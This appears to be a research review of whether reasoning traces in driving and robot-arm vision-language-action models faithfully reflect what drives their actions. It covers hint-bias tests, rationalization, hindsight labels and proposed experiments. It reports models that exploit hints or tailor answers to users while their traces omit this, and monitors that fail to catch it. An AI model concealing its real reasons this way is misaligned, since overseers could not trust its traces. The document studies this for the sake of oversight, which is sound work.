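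**Influence of recent motion.** In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) altered one of Alpamayo-1.5's inputs at a time on 120 clips and measured how far the planned path moved. Along the direction of travel, removing the motion history had roughly ten times the effect of blanking the cameras, and swapping the reasoning trace had the smallest effect. On 120 unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, motion history still had about twelve times as much effect as vision. DeepThinkVLA has no comparable input, since *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes the model as using only images and language, without readings of the arm's own state.

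The car should depend on its motion to some extent, because a plan for the next six seconds has to start from the present speed, and a model that doesn't know the speed will misplace every later point. But the finding affects how to read the camera-blanking scale. If blanking the cameras hardly changes the planned speed, an edit about braking can match that response without changing the speed much, and even a fifth of the response is small.

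Cercola and colleagues also turned a stopped vehicle, 8 m ahead in a simulator, from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of traces containing a call to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m, and in the wrong direction. This is not strong evidence that the text had no effect on the plan, because at that range most plans already had the car braking almost to a standstill, leaving little for the text to change, and turning the vehicle also changed the images.

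Motion history can't be the whole explanation. In the green-light scene, neither driving model followed the rationales when motion history was masked but the images remained. Motion history was also much less dominant for sideways movement. If it reduces the text's influence, edits about direction should have more effect than edits about speed. Manalu and colleagues could check this by separating the two kinds of edit in their existing results.

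**The route from text to motion.** AutoVLA produces both text and motion with one network, but it responded less to changed decisions than Alpamayo-1.5, which produces motion through a separate action expert. The driving results therefore don't fit the idea that text might have more influence when one network produces both, as in DeepThinkVLA, than when the text reaches the motion through a separate expert, as in the Alpamayo models, or a single embedding, as in ORION.

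Alpamayo-1.5's action expert, which generates its trajectories, can also brake. When Cercola and colleagues pushed it towards stopping without changing its weights, the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. They supplied the obstacle's exact position, which the model would normally have to estimate. Still, the result suggests that the model's weak response to text isn't due to an inability to produce the motion the text calls for.

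The two Alpamayo models share a route and an input format, so training is the most likely reason for their different responses. The source of the reasoning labels may matter as well as the reward. Labels written after seeing a recorded drive can be plausible without containing what determined the motion, and a network can learn to produce the reasoning and the motion without connecting them. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the labels from a rule-based planner. A program turns the planner's record of constraints, candidate paths and safety checks into text, and the driving model learns to write this text followed by the planner's trajectory. These labels accurately describe the planner's reasoning, but they don't ensure that the trained model uses its own text, because it can still learn to predict the planner's path from the images and motion history.

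Of the four explanations, the need for language best explains when the arm followed its trace, and training best explains the difference between the two Alpamayo models. Motion history probably helps explain why text has only a weak effect on a car's speed. The evidence for the route is the weakest, though no study has varied it while keeping everything else the same.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

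The closest driving equivalent of the arm experiment would use a junction where a car could reasonably turn left, turn right or go straight on. The researchers would withhold the driving instruction or give a false one, insert a trace that names one exit, and record which exit the car takes. For comparison, they would repeat the test at the same junction with a correct instruction. Starting from a standstill would keep the car's recent motion from revealing a turn. Separate runs from a moving start could test sentences about braking.

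Training eight versions of one driving model would test the other explanations. The versions would cover every combination of three choices: with or without motion history, with motion as tokens or from an action expert, and with demonstrations alone or with an added reward for consistency. Retraining is better than masking an input in a finished model, because a model may behave strangely without an input it has always had.

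| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Language has to supply the goal | All eight versions take the exit named in the trace when the instruction is missing, but seldom when a correct instruction contradicts the trace |
| Motion history crowds out the text | Versions without motion history respond more to sentences about braking |
| The route weakens the text | Versions that generate motion as tokens follow the trace more often |
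| Training creates the link | Versions trained with the consistency reward follow the trace more often |

Several of these results could occur together, and the design would show how large each effect is. As a first step that needs no training, researchers could run Alpamayo-R1 through such junctions without an instruction and insert traces that name an exit. If it took whichever exit the trace named, it would probably be responding weakly to negated and borrowed decisions on ordinary roads because it needs the text so little there.

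## Biasing features: influences the reasoning does not mention

The biasing-feature test looks for influences on the output that the reasoning trace leaves out. Researchers add a misleading cue to the input and, if the output shifts towards the cue, check whether the trace mentions it. Editing the trace can't reveal these influences, though it can show that the output depends on what the trace contains.

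### How the test works in text

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. In one version, the prompt begins with worked examples whose correct answer is always option (A), followed by a new question with a different correct option. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without the pattern and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with the pattern in place.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moved to the option that the pattern favours.
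4. Count how many of those traces mention the pattern.

Suppose the model chooses (C) without the pattern and (A) with it, and the new trace argues for (A) from the facts of the question. Unless the answer varies by chance, the pattern must have contributed, because nothing else changed. Yet someone who read the trace would think the model chose (A) because of the facts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found that such cues systematically shifted answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks without appearing in the traces.

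*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, using multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, this appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time. That result may be the most relevant to robotics, because a robot policy would usually pick up a misleading cue during training, not from a sentence in its prompt.

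### Figures from 2026

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint:

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Traces that acknowledged it |
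|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Illicit access | Someone took the answer from a protected database | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in theirs. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgment and possibly updates to the model. The criterion alone can change the rate substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% from three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases. A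 rate from this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the rule for counting a mention.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues that are harder to recognize as hints. In one scenario, the model gives a view on a county's vote about resettling refugees, and the cue either states the user's politics or leaves the model to infer them from raw material such as emails. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files.

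Their criterion requires the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than requiring it to mention the cue. Every model met the criterion more often when the cue stated the preference than when the model had to infer it, and more often when the cue was in the user's message than in a tool result. The gap between the two locations ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A robot policy receives most of its information as raw images without summaries, so the results for inferred cues probably better indicate what its traces would leave out.

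Gema and colleagues also asked a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. When the cues came from tool results, it did not do detectably better with the trace and the answer than with the answer alone.

Reasoning can weaken a cue's effect without the trace mentioning the cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports how often models followed a user's suggestion of the form "I think the answer is X." In a version of Tulu 3 trained with reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering lowered the rate from 90% to 1% on arithmetic, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. A keyword search of 109 traces from Tulu 3 and a similar model, all from knowledge questions where the model followed the suggestion, found no reference to the suggestion, although nine of the stored traces were cut short.

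### Cues in images

Robot policies are built on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran the test on such models in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures the cue's influence, and they analysed traces only where this difference was statistically significant.

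The cues in the text had counterparts in the image. A hint could appear in the question or as writing on the picture. Asterisks could mark an answer option, or a thicker outline could mark an object. The options could appear in a different order, or the objects could swap left and right positions.

Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned these influences far more often than the others, but they mentioned image cues less often than text cues. They hardly ever mentioned the thicker outline or the left-right position. Models trained only on examples practically never mentioned a cue, however strongly it affected them. Many robot policies learn only by imitating demonstrations, so there is reason to expect that they will rarely mention such cues either.

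Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested biases that models had learned from ordinary training data. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, every model said at significant rates that it had relied on the background. When judging whether a celebrity's hair was blond, no model gave the person's gender as a reason, although gender influenced the answers and many traces mentioned it. A keyword search would have counted those traces as mentioning the influence. The researchers hypothesize that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, such as a lake behind a water bird, but they have no theory to explain this.

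In some traces, the reasoning correctly pointed to one answer, but the model then abruptly gave the other without mentioning the cue. The equivalent warning sign in a robot would be a trace that names the right object while the arm reaches for another. These reversals were less common with image cues in the vision-language models, so checking for them would probably miss many of the cases that matter for robots.

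### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test treats incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any short description must leave some of it out. A trace might omit the hint but still describe other considerations that affected the answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small language models, in which at least 80% of the affected traces didn't mention the hint. When they replaced those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. They also trained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. The traces were therefore often related to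 how the models reached their answers, even though they didn't mention the hint.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the estimate for gemma-3-4b was close to 0.9 at k = 16. They take the increase in this chance with k as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out to save space.

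This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

So a model that almost always omits the hint can produce the same result, and a supervisor normally sees one trace, not 16. Zaman and Srivastava answer a similar worry by noting that the estimate barely rose for hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, but a rate of mention near zero would also give a flat curve. Their automatic judge adds uncertainty, because only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and one false report among 16 traces is enough for the hint to count as mentioned. Lack of space as an explanation for the omissions is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues that traces omitting the hint were longer than those mentioning it.

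Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Write x for the question, x_h for the question with the hint, c for the trace written without it and c_h for the trace written with it. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

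In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the hint but using the trace written with it gives 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models with the professor hint, even though the traces didn't mention it. Much of the hint's influence passed through the text, so the traces did more than justify an answer the model had already settled on.

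However, a trace can be misleading even when the indirect effect is large. A professor's opinion might lead a model to write only the arguments for (A), and those arguments might then determine its answer. Someone reading the trace could follow every step without learning why the arguments were so one-sided.

Relying only on edits to the trace also has drawbacks. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that an edited trace is unusual input for the model, and that a hidden factor could influence both the trace and the answer. Gema and colleagues accept the distinction behind the objection and present their rate as a measure of what the trace reports, not of whether the trace caused the answer. A trace that omits the hint is an incomplete guide to the output, but the reasons it gives may still be true.

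### What plays the part of the hint for a robot

Robots seldom receive notes from professors, but their training data contain many accidental regularities.

For a driving model, the car's own recent motion could be a biasing feature. In experiments by Cercola and colleagues, it affected Alpamayo-1.5's planned speed far more than the camera images did. Some of this influence is justified, because the car's speed helps predict where it will be in half a second. But the model shouldn't keep going towards a stopped lorry just because the car has been driving steadily.

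A policy may rely on where an object usually is. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies in which the instruction selects a path or location from training, and the camera image only adjusts the movement. Such a policy may still be able to locate the object in the image, so its reasoning trace could give the correct position while the arm goes to the usual one.

A single word can have a similar effect. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombines instructions and layouts so that familiar associations no longer hold. The policy GR00T-N1.6 followed 100% of the instructions that gave a position but only 5% of those that described the target by a property such as colour. The word "red" triggered a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was.

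The clearest evidence concerns colours, backgrounds and camera angles. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained policies on pairs of tasks in which an irrelevant visual cue always matched the instruction. In one pair, a real arm had to put a cup on the left or right target. The cup was always purple in demonstrations of the left task and green in those of the right task. At test time they mismatched the cues and instructions, for example by asking for the right target with a purple cup. Their shortcut rate is the share of these mismatched episodes in which the arm attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the instruction.

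The table compares two policies trained on the same demonstrations. They have the same design, but SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language model.

| Cue | Setting | Shortcut rate, SmolVLA | Shortcut rate, SmolVLA-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | Simulation | 0% | 45% |
| Table background | Simulation | 0% | 100% |
| Cup colour | Real arm | 0% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and a towel in the background | Real arm | 27.5% | 100% |

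The better-known policy π0 followed the camera angle rather than the instruction in 99% of episodes where the two conflicted. When they matched, as in training, it succeeded 70% of the time, so an ordinary evaluation would not have exposed the problem.

The shortcut rate, unlike the success rate, distinguishes failures that follow the cue from other failures. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of the crossed episodes with a changed camera angle, but it never went for the wrong bowl. Because it failed without following the cue, a trace that didn't mention the camera angle would have left nothing out.

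Gerigk and colleagues score only the motion, so their experiments test whether the cue changes the output but not whether a reasoning trace would mention it.

### Traces with little room for the influence

A language model can write "the professor says (A), so I'll go with that" anywhere in its trace. Many robot policies are more restricted because their traces follow a fixed format. CoTinyVLA's notes, for example, give only the current step, the gripper's state and the next movement, and have no place for a reason. The Embodied Chain-of-Thought trace has fields for the reasons behind the current step and the next movement, but a policy can fill them in without mentioning an irrelevant cue. If a purple cup draws the arm to the left, the policy can write "move left" and explain that the target is on the left.

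Alpamayo's one-sentence trace also includes a cause, but its training examples typically explain driving decisions by something in the scene, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. A model that imitates these examples is unlikely to write that it kept its speed because it had been driving at that speed. ORION works through questions and answers, so a researcher could add a question about the car's recent motion, but the reply might not show what the model's usual trace would contain.

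A mention rate near zero could therefore come from the trace's format or from its training examples. In either case it would still matter to a supervisor, who can't learn about the influence from the trace. But the supervisor couldn't tell from the rate whether the policy is unable to report the influence or could report it and doesn't.

Asking for fuller disclosure may not solve this. Gema and colleagues instructed their language models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in unreported influence between cues in user messages and cues in tool results for seven of the 15 models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, much of the narrowing came from a rise in unreported influence from user messages. A robot policy trained on a few templates would probably follow such an instruction even less reliably.

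### Erasing the object that the trace cites

Manalu and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction. They took an object that a driving model's trace gave as the cause of its decision, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again so that it produced a new trace and a new trajectory. (Other researchers instead paint a hazard into the scene.)

The experiment depends on erasing the object completely. A program extracted the object's name from the trace and outlined the object in each frame and camera view, and people corrected the outlines by hand. Five people then rated clips edited with three removal methods. The researchers chose ObjectClear, which averaged 4.61 out of 5 and also removes shadows and reflections. They excluded scenes where a clue to the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5,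 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The result can take four forms:

| New trace | New trajectory | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the object | Changes | The object influenced both, though the trajectory need not have followed the text |
| Drops the object | Stays the same | The text depended on seeing the object, but the trajectory didn't need it |
| Still cites the object | Changes | The trajectory depended on seeing the object, but the text didn't |
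| Still cites the object | Stays the same | Neither depended on seeing the object |

In the scenes they evaluated, the new traces consistently dropped the erased object, but the trajectories did not always match the new decision. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues judged the results by inspection and give no rates, so it isn't clear how common such cases were.

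An unchanged trajectory doesn't prove that the stated cause was false, because the car may have had a second good reason for the same path. The researchers also kept the car's original motion history, recorded while the object was there. If the car had already slowed for the truck, its recent speeds would still reflect the truck after they removed it from the images. The motion history could then be an unstated cause of the unchanged path. Repeating the test only in scenes where the object appeared too recently to affect the car's motion would reduce this problem.

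Erasing an object tests whether a cause stated in the trace affects the action, whereas Turpin and colleagues' method looks for causes the trace leaves out. A trace can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a car might brake for the pedestrian its trace mentions, but brake much harder because the scene resembles a junction where the cars in its training data always stopped. The trace would pass the erasure test, which wouldn't reveal the junction's influence.

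### A protocol for a robot policy

A limited search found no published experiment that tests both whether a cue changes a reasoning policy's motion and whether the trace mentions the cue. Most of the parts for such an experiment exist, however, and it could be based on the cup task used by Gerigk and colleagues.

**Training.** The experiment would train a reasoning policy to put a cup on the left or right target as instructed. In every demonstration, purple cups go left and green cups go right, and a blue towel is in view whenever the cup is purple. The towel makes the cue stronger. With cup colour alone, SmolVLA-V1 took the shortcut in only 7 of 40 crossed episodes, which would leave too few traces to study. The experiment would also train a second policy on the same tasks, with the colours and towel balanced across the two sides, to measure how often the arm goes to the wrong side for other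 reasons.

If the trace has no field for reasons, the experimenter should add one before the motor commands so that the policy has a place to report the cue. The demonstrations of the two cup tasks should omit this field, because a label such as "the instruction says left" would teach the policy to write that regardless of what moved the arm. Other tasks can teach the policy to use the field. In some of them, colour should be a legitimate reason, as when the instruction gives a rule for sorting blocks by colour. These rules should vary so that no colour is consistently paired with one side. During the test, software inserts the field's name and the policy completes it. The policy should also complete the field correctly on new sorting tasks. Otherwise, its failure to mention the cup's colour would be weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

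A reversal test should cover all four combinations of instruction and cue, with at least a few hundred episodes in total. In simulation, researchers can also repeat each episode with the same starting position and random seed, changing only the cue. If the arm changes sides, the cue made the difference in that episode.

**Scores.** Let S be the share of crossed episodes in which the arm goes to the side that matches the cue. Let M be the share of those episodes in which the trace gives the colour or the towel as a reason for choosing that side. Describing the cup as purple doesn't count, just as mentioning a celebrity's gender didn't count as relying on it. Then

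unmentioned influence = S(1 − M)

This has the same form as Gema and colleagues' measure for language models. If the arm follows the cue in 80% of crossed episodes and the cue appears as a reason in the traces of 5% of those, S is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The balanced policy's rate of wrong choices shows how much of S is ordinary error. If the cue appears in none of 100 relevant traces, the true rate of mention could still be as high as about 3%.

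The researchers should also record which side the trace names when the arm follows the cue:

| What the trace contains | What a supervisor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The wrong side, with the colour or towel as the reason | The mistake and its cause |
| The wrong side, with another reason or none | The mistake, but not its cause |
| The instructed side | Neither, until the arm moves |

A single mention rate would combine the last two rows, even though a supervisor could stop the arm in time in one case and would have no warning in the other.

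To address Zaman and Srivastava's objection, the researchers can remove any words about the cup's colour or the towel from the traces, then swap the traces between paired episodes that differ only in the cue. If the arm goes to the side named in the inserted trace, the cue works at least partly through the text, even when the text doesn't mention it. If the arm still goes to the side that matches the cue in the image, the cue affects the motion directly.

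A driving version of this test could use motion history and would not require retraining. Researchers would show a model the same images with two different histories, one in which the car has been braking and one in which it has been accelerating, both ending at the same position and speed. The two plans could reasonably differ over the next second, because a car's acceleration can't change instantly. But if only one plan stops for a red light, the history has influenced a decision it shouldn't determine. The trace should then mention the car's recent motion, or at least change its stated decision along with the trajectory.

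## Post-hoc rationalization: reasoning that follows the decision

A policy may leave an influence out of its trace because it had already chosen its action before it wrote anything. The trace is then a post-hoc rationalization. Researchers use this idea for three situations that call for different tests:

- The network settles on an action early, and the trace argues for it.
- The policy learns from reasoning that an annotator wrote after seeing what the driver or robot did.
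- The designers have the policy act first and explain itself afterwards.

A reader can see from the output that the reasoning followed the decision only when the policy acts before writing its trace. If the decision was made before the trace was written, or the label was written with hindsight, the trace still comes before the action, so the order of the text doesn't reveal either case.

### Contradictory answers in language models

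Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for early decisions without editing a trace or planting a cue. They asked language models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. The answers can't both be yes, and they can both be no only if X and Y are equal. Yet models sometimes produced coherent arguments for yes both times, or for no both times.

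Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and gives lengths that support this. When asked whether B is longer than A, it gives different lengths and answers yes again. Each trace looks sound by itself, but the pair suggests that the model leaned towards yes and produced lengths to fit. Random mistakes would also produce some contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for systematic ones. They attribute these to a bias towards yes or no, but call their evidence preliminary.

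Truncation and inserted errors can miss this kind of rationalization, because the invented lengths may still determine the yes.

A robot version could use two identical cups and two instructions, one asking for the cup nearer the gripper and the other for the cup farther away. If the policy reaches for the left cup both times, and each time writes that the left cup fits the description, it has contradicted itself in the same way.

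### Driving reasoning as a by-product

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that driving models learn to write reasoning that doesn't cause their plans. Under their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, a model plans mainly from "textual priors" (the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal), and the reasoning is a by-product of training.

To test the idea, they built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from recorded drives and kept the images, priors and reasoning separate, which let them remove one and train a new model on the rest. The table gives scores out of 100 over a three-second horizon for four models with the same base network.

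| What the model was trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made no difference, while removing the priors lowered both scores considerably. But a model without camera images also did as well as the full model. The car's own motion apparently predicted its path over three seconds so well that images and reasoning could add little.

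Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one model's path depends on its trace. One network might draw the path directly from the car's speed, while another might use the speed to write "keep going" and then draw the path from those words. Both could get the same score, although only the second uses its trace. Training without reasoning would produce the first network, and we couldn't tell from its score how the second one works.

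A difference in scores between policies with and without reasoning wouldn't show whether the reasoning influences the actions, because training on reasoning can also improve policies that don't generate it at run time. To test how a model's reasoning trace affects its actions, researchers have to change the text of the trace while keeping the model's weights and the scene fixed.

Song and colleagues also ran a test of this kind. In the trace of the model trained with everything, they replaced the driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Both should have fallen much further if the model had usually followed the new decision. This supports the hypothesis better than the training comparisons do, at least for this model. However, they left the rest of the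 trace unchanged, and an average score can hide small shifts in the path or large ones in a few scenes. The hypothesis also doesn't hold for every driving model. Edited text has no effect on some, but Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changed decisions.

The evidence from attention is less clear than Song and colleagues suggest. Attention measures how much weight a network gives to earlier tokens as it generates new ones. While their model generated its path, the priors received 27.0% of the attention in the final layer, the reasoning 19.4% and the images 1.8%. But in the shallow and middle layers, the reasoning received more than the priors. Attention also doesn't show that the network used a token, because a token can receive attention without changing the output.

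Reinforcement learning didn't restore the link between the trace and the path in their experiments. Their rewards covered position and speed accuracy and output format, but not agreement between the stated decision and the path. The model could therefore get the full reward without using its trace, so the result is weak evidence about training that rewards consistency directly.

In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's position history, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. They kept the images and the current state unchanged. In every output they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for the scene, such as an argument for a left turn, but planned a move in the opposite direction.

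These traces are better described as by-products than as rationalizations in the strict sense, because the text seems to have come from the images and the path from the motion history. A rationalization of a settled plan would have given reasons for the right turn the model was about to make. A supervisor can catch a mismatch like this one with a program that compares the text with the plan, but a successful rationalization would pass this check because it agrees with the plan.

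### Reasoning labels written with hindsight

A recorded drive contains images and motion but not the driver's reasoning, which has to be added later. In Song and colleagues' dataset, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from the images, a list of the objects, lanes and traffic lights in the scene, and the path the human driver went on to take. It was instructed to keep a predictive tone and not to mention the known future, so the labels read like forecasts even though they were written with access to the outcome.

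Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of these labels and sent back two. They checked whether the label described the scene correctly, whether its logic was sound and whether it agreed with the driver's path. A sensible reason would pass all three checks even if the driver had never thought of it.

In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how knowing the path affects the labels. Their annotator was a large vision-language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and people scored what it wrote. The team chose 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, came to a stop or turned sharply, because the path in these scenes can't be guessed by assuming the car carries on as before. The annotator wrote about each scene twice, with the same images and instructions, but only one of the prompts included ten points of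 the recorded path, covering the next five seconds.

| | Path hidden | Path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with severe hallucinations | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Comparisons in which raters preferred this text | 60.5% | 24.0% |

In one example, the annotator saw the path and invented a sign that required a turn. Neither prompt asked it to justify a known action, so seeing the path was enough to cause the difference. Huang and colleagues call this trajectory anchoring bias. Raters also scored the texts written with the path lower on causal faithfulness, which combined grounding in the scene, absence of invented content, specificity and coherence. This score measures how well the reasoning fits the scene, not whether it reflects the process behind an action.

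The finding that half of the texts had severe hallucinations is hard to reconcile with the two rejections in 5,000 that Song and colleagues report. Several differences may explain the gap. GPT-4.1 received a correct list of what was in the scene, so it was less likely to invent anything, and Huang and colleagues picked difficult scenes. Song and colleagues' reviewers also had to check the labels against the recorded path, which may have anchored them too.

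When the path is hidden, the annotator may recommend something the driver didn't do, and a label that calls for braking is of little use if the car accelerates in the recording. Even with the path hidden, the annotator still invented things in 29 of the 100 scenes.

### What a policy may learn from such labels

A policy trained on these labels has no access to its future path when it writes a trace. If the labels often cite evidence that isn't in the images, the policy can't learn to detect that evidence. It may instead learn to predict the manoeuvre first and then write a typical reason for it, so its traces would be rationalizations like the annotator's.

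Hindsight could also make the motion depend more on the trace. Suppose the images don't show whether the driver will turn right, but the label does because its writer had seen the path. During training, the policy can then reduce its error by reading the turn from the label. When it drives, it has to write the trace without that information, and a wrong guess would affect the motion. Such a policy would reliably follow an error inserted into its trace, even though its stated reasons were made up. In Song and colleagues' data, the car's motion already predicted most of the path, so reading the label could have reduced their model's error only a little.

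An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training two copies of a policy, one on labels written with the path shown and one on labels written with it hidden. Researchers would then edit the traces to see whether the motion changes to match, and erase the objects the traces mention from the scene to see whether the stated reasons change. Both sets of labels would have to agree with the recorded manoeuvre. Otherwise, the label sets would differ in more than whether the path was visible when they were written.

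Anchoring can also happen while a model is choosing a path. Huang and colleagues gave vision-language models a scene and several candidate paths, one of which closely matched the recorded path. When Qwen3-VL-8B saw the candidates from the start, it picked the right one in 28.1% of 500 scenes. When it had to commit to a decision before seeing them, it picked the right one in 56.6%. After training with the same reward for correct choices, the figures were 61.1% and 76.4%. They think that seeing the options leads the model to build its reasoning around a favourite. That is plausible, but accuracy doesn't show which reasons the model used, and splitting the task into two stages may help in other ways.

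### Selecting reasoning that predicts the action

Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, accept that the writer of a label knows the action and try to keep only the useful text. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, starts from the kinds of fields found in Embodied Chain-of-Thought traces, such as the plan, the visible objects and the next movement. It then works in four steps:

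1. Drop fields at random to get many different traces for each demonstration.
2. Train one model in two roles, one that writes a trace and then an action, and one that sees the action and proposes a trace for it.
3. Draw several proposed traces for each demonstration, give each a weight, and pick one with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Train a new policy on the chosen traces.

Let p stand for the model that writes a trace before acting and q for the one that sees the action first. The weight of a trace z is

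w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a) = p(a | z, o) × p(z | o) / q(z | o, a)

The factor p(a | z, o) favours traces that make the demonstrated action likely. The ratio p(z | o) / q(z | o, a) counts against text that the model would have been unlikely to write without seeing the action.

In an invented example, q proposes two traces, each with probability 0.04. After the first, the demonstrated action has probability 0.6, and the model would have written that trace unprompted with probability 0.02, so its weight is 0.6 × 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.30. After the second, the action has probability 0.8, but the model would have written that trace unprompted with probability only 0.001, so its weight is 0.02. The method picks the first trace about 94% of the time, although the second predicts the action better.

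Ganai and colleagues tested the method on arms, legged robots and driving. They report 28% higher manipulation success, a 101% better navigation score and a 21% lower collision measure than with models that reason about every available field. On LIBERO-90, the selected traces were about half as long. When they applied the method only to the list of visible objects, the share of traces that named only objects relevant to the task rose from 0.03% to more than 25%.

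On LIBERO-90, the method favoured fields that give the next movement, the gripper position and the current subtask, and it tended to drop fields that explain why the subtask or movement is appropriate. Once a trace contains "move left", the reason for moving left does little to help predict the action. This kind of selection therefore makes traces more useful for predicting actions but may remove the part that a supervisor would read to understand the robot.

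Even if a trace predicts the action in the data, it may not cause the action in the new policy, which might still compute its motion from the image. The method can reduce hindsight in the labels but not rule it out, because the candidates come from a model that has seen the action.

### Acting before explaining

Lin and colleagues, whose driving experiments appeared earlier as an example of measurement, put the action first on purpose. A policy that thinks before acting has the form introduced at the start:

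p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

Their alternative, which they call decide-then-explain, reverses the order:

p(a, z | o) = p(a | o) p(z | a, o)

The order of the explanation and the action determines what the network can use when it produces each one. If the action comes first, it can't depend on the words of the explanation, because they don't exist yet.

Lin and colleagues' fixed false trace described a right-turn exit sign in every scene and ended with the decision to turn right. When the trace came before the model's decision, this false version cut F1 on the car-park navigation task from 72.14% to 11.84%. To check that the model wasn't merely copying words, they then kept the model's own trace and reversed only the directions. F1 was 16.80%, and they inferred that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning.

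The second experiment doesn't rule out copying, because the reversed words include the final decision. In the published example, the edited trace still mentions a left-turn sign for the elevator but ends with the decision to turn right. A model that then turns right has followed the last line despite the contrary evidence in the trace. Changing the sign and deleting the last line would show whether the model can infer the decision from the evidence.

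Acting first gave slightly better results than thinking first. The table shows F1 on the navigation task and ADE against the recorded path on the waypoint task.

| Training | Order when running | Navigation F1 | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Act only | 73.49% | 1.82 m |
| Think first | Think first | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Act first | Act first | 74.50% | 1.80 m |
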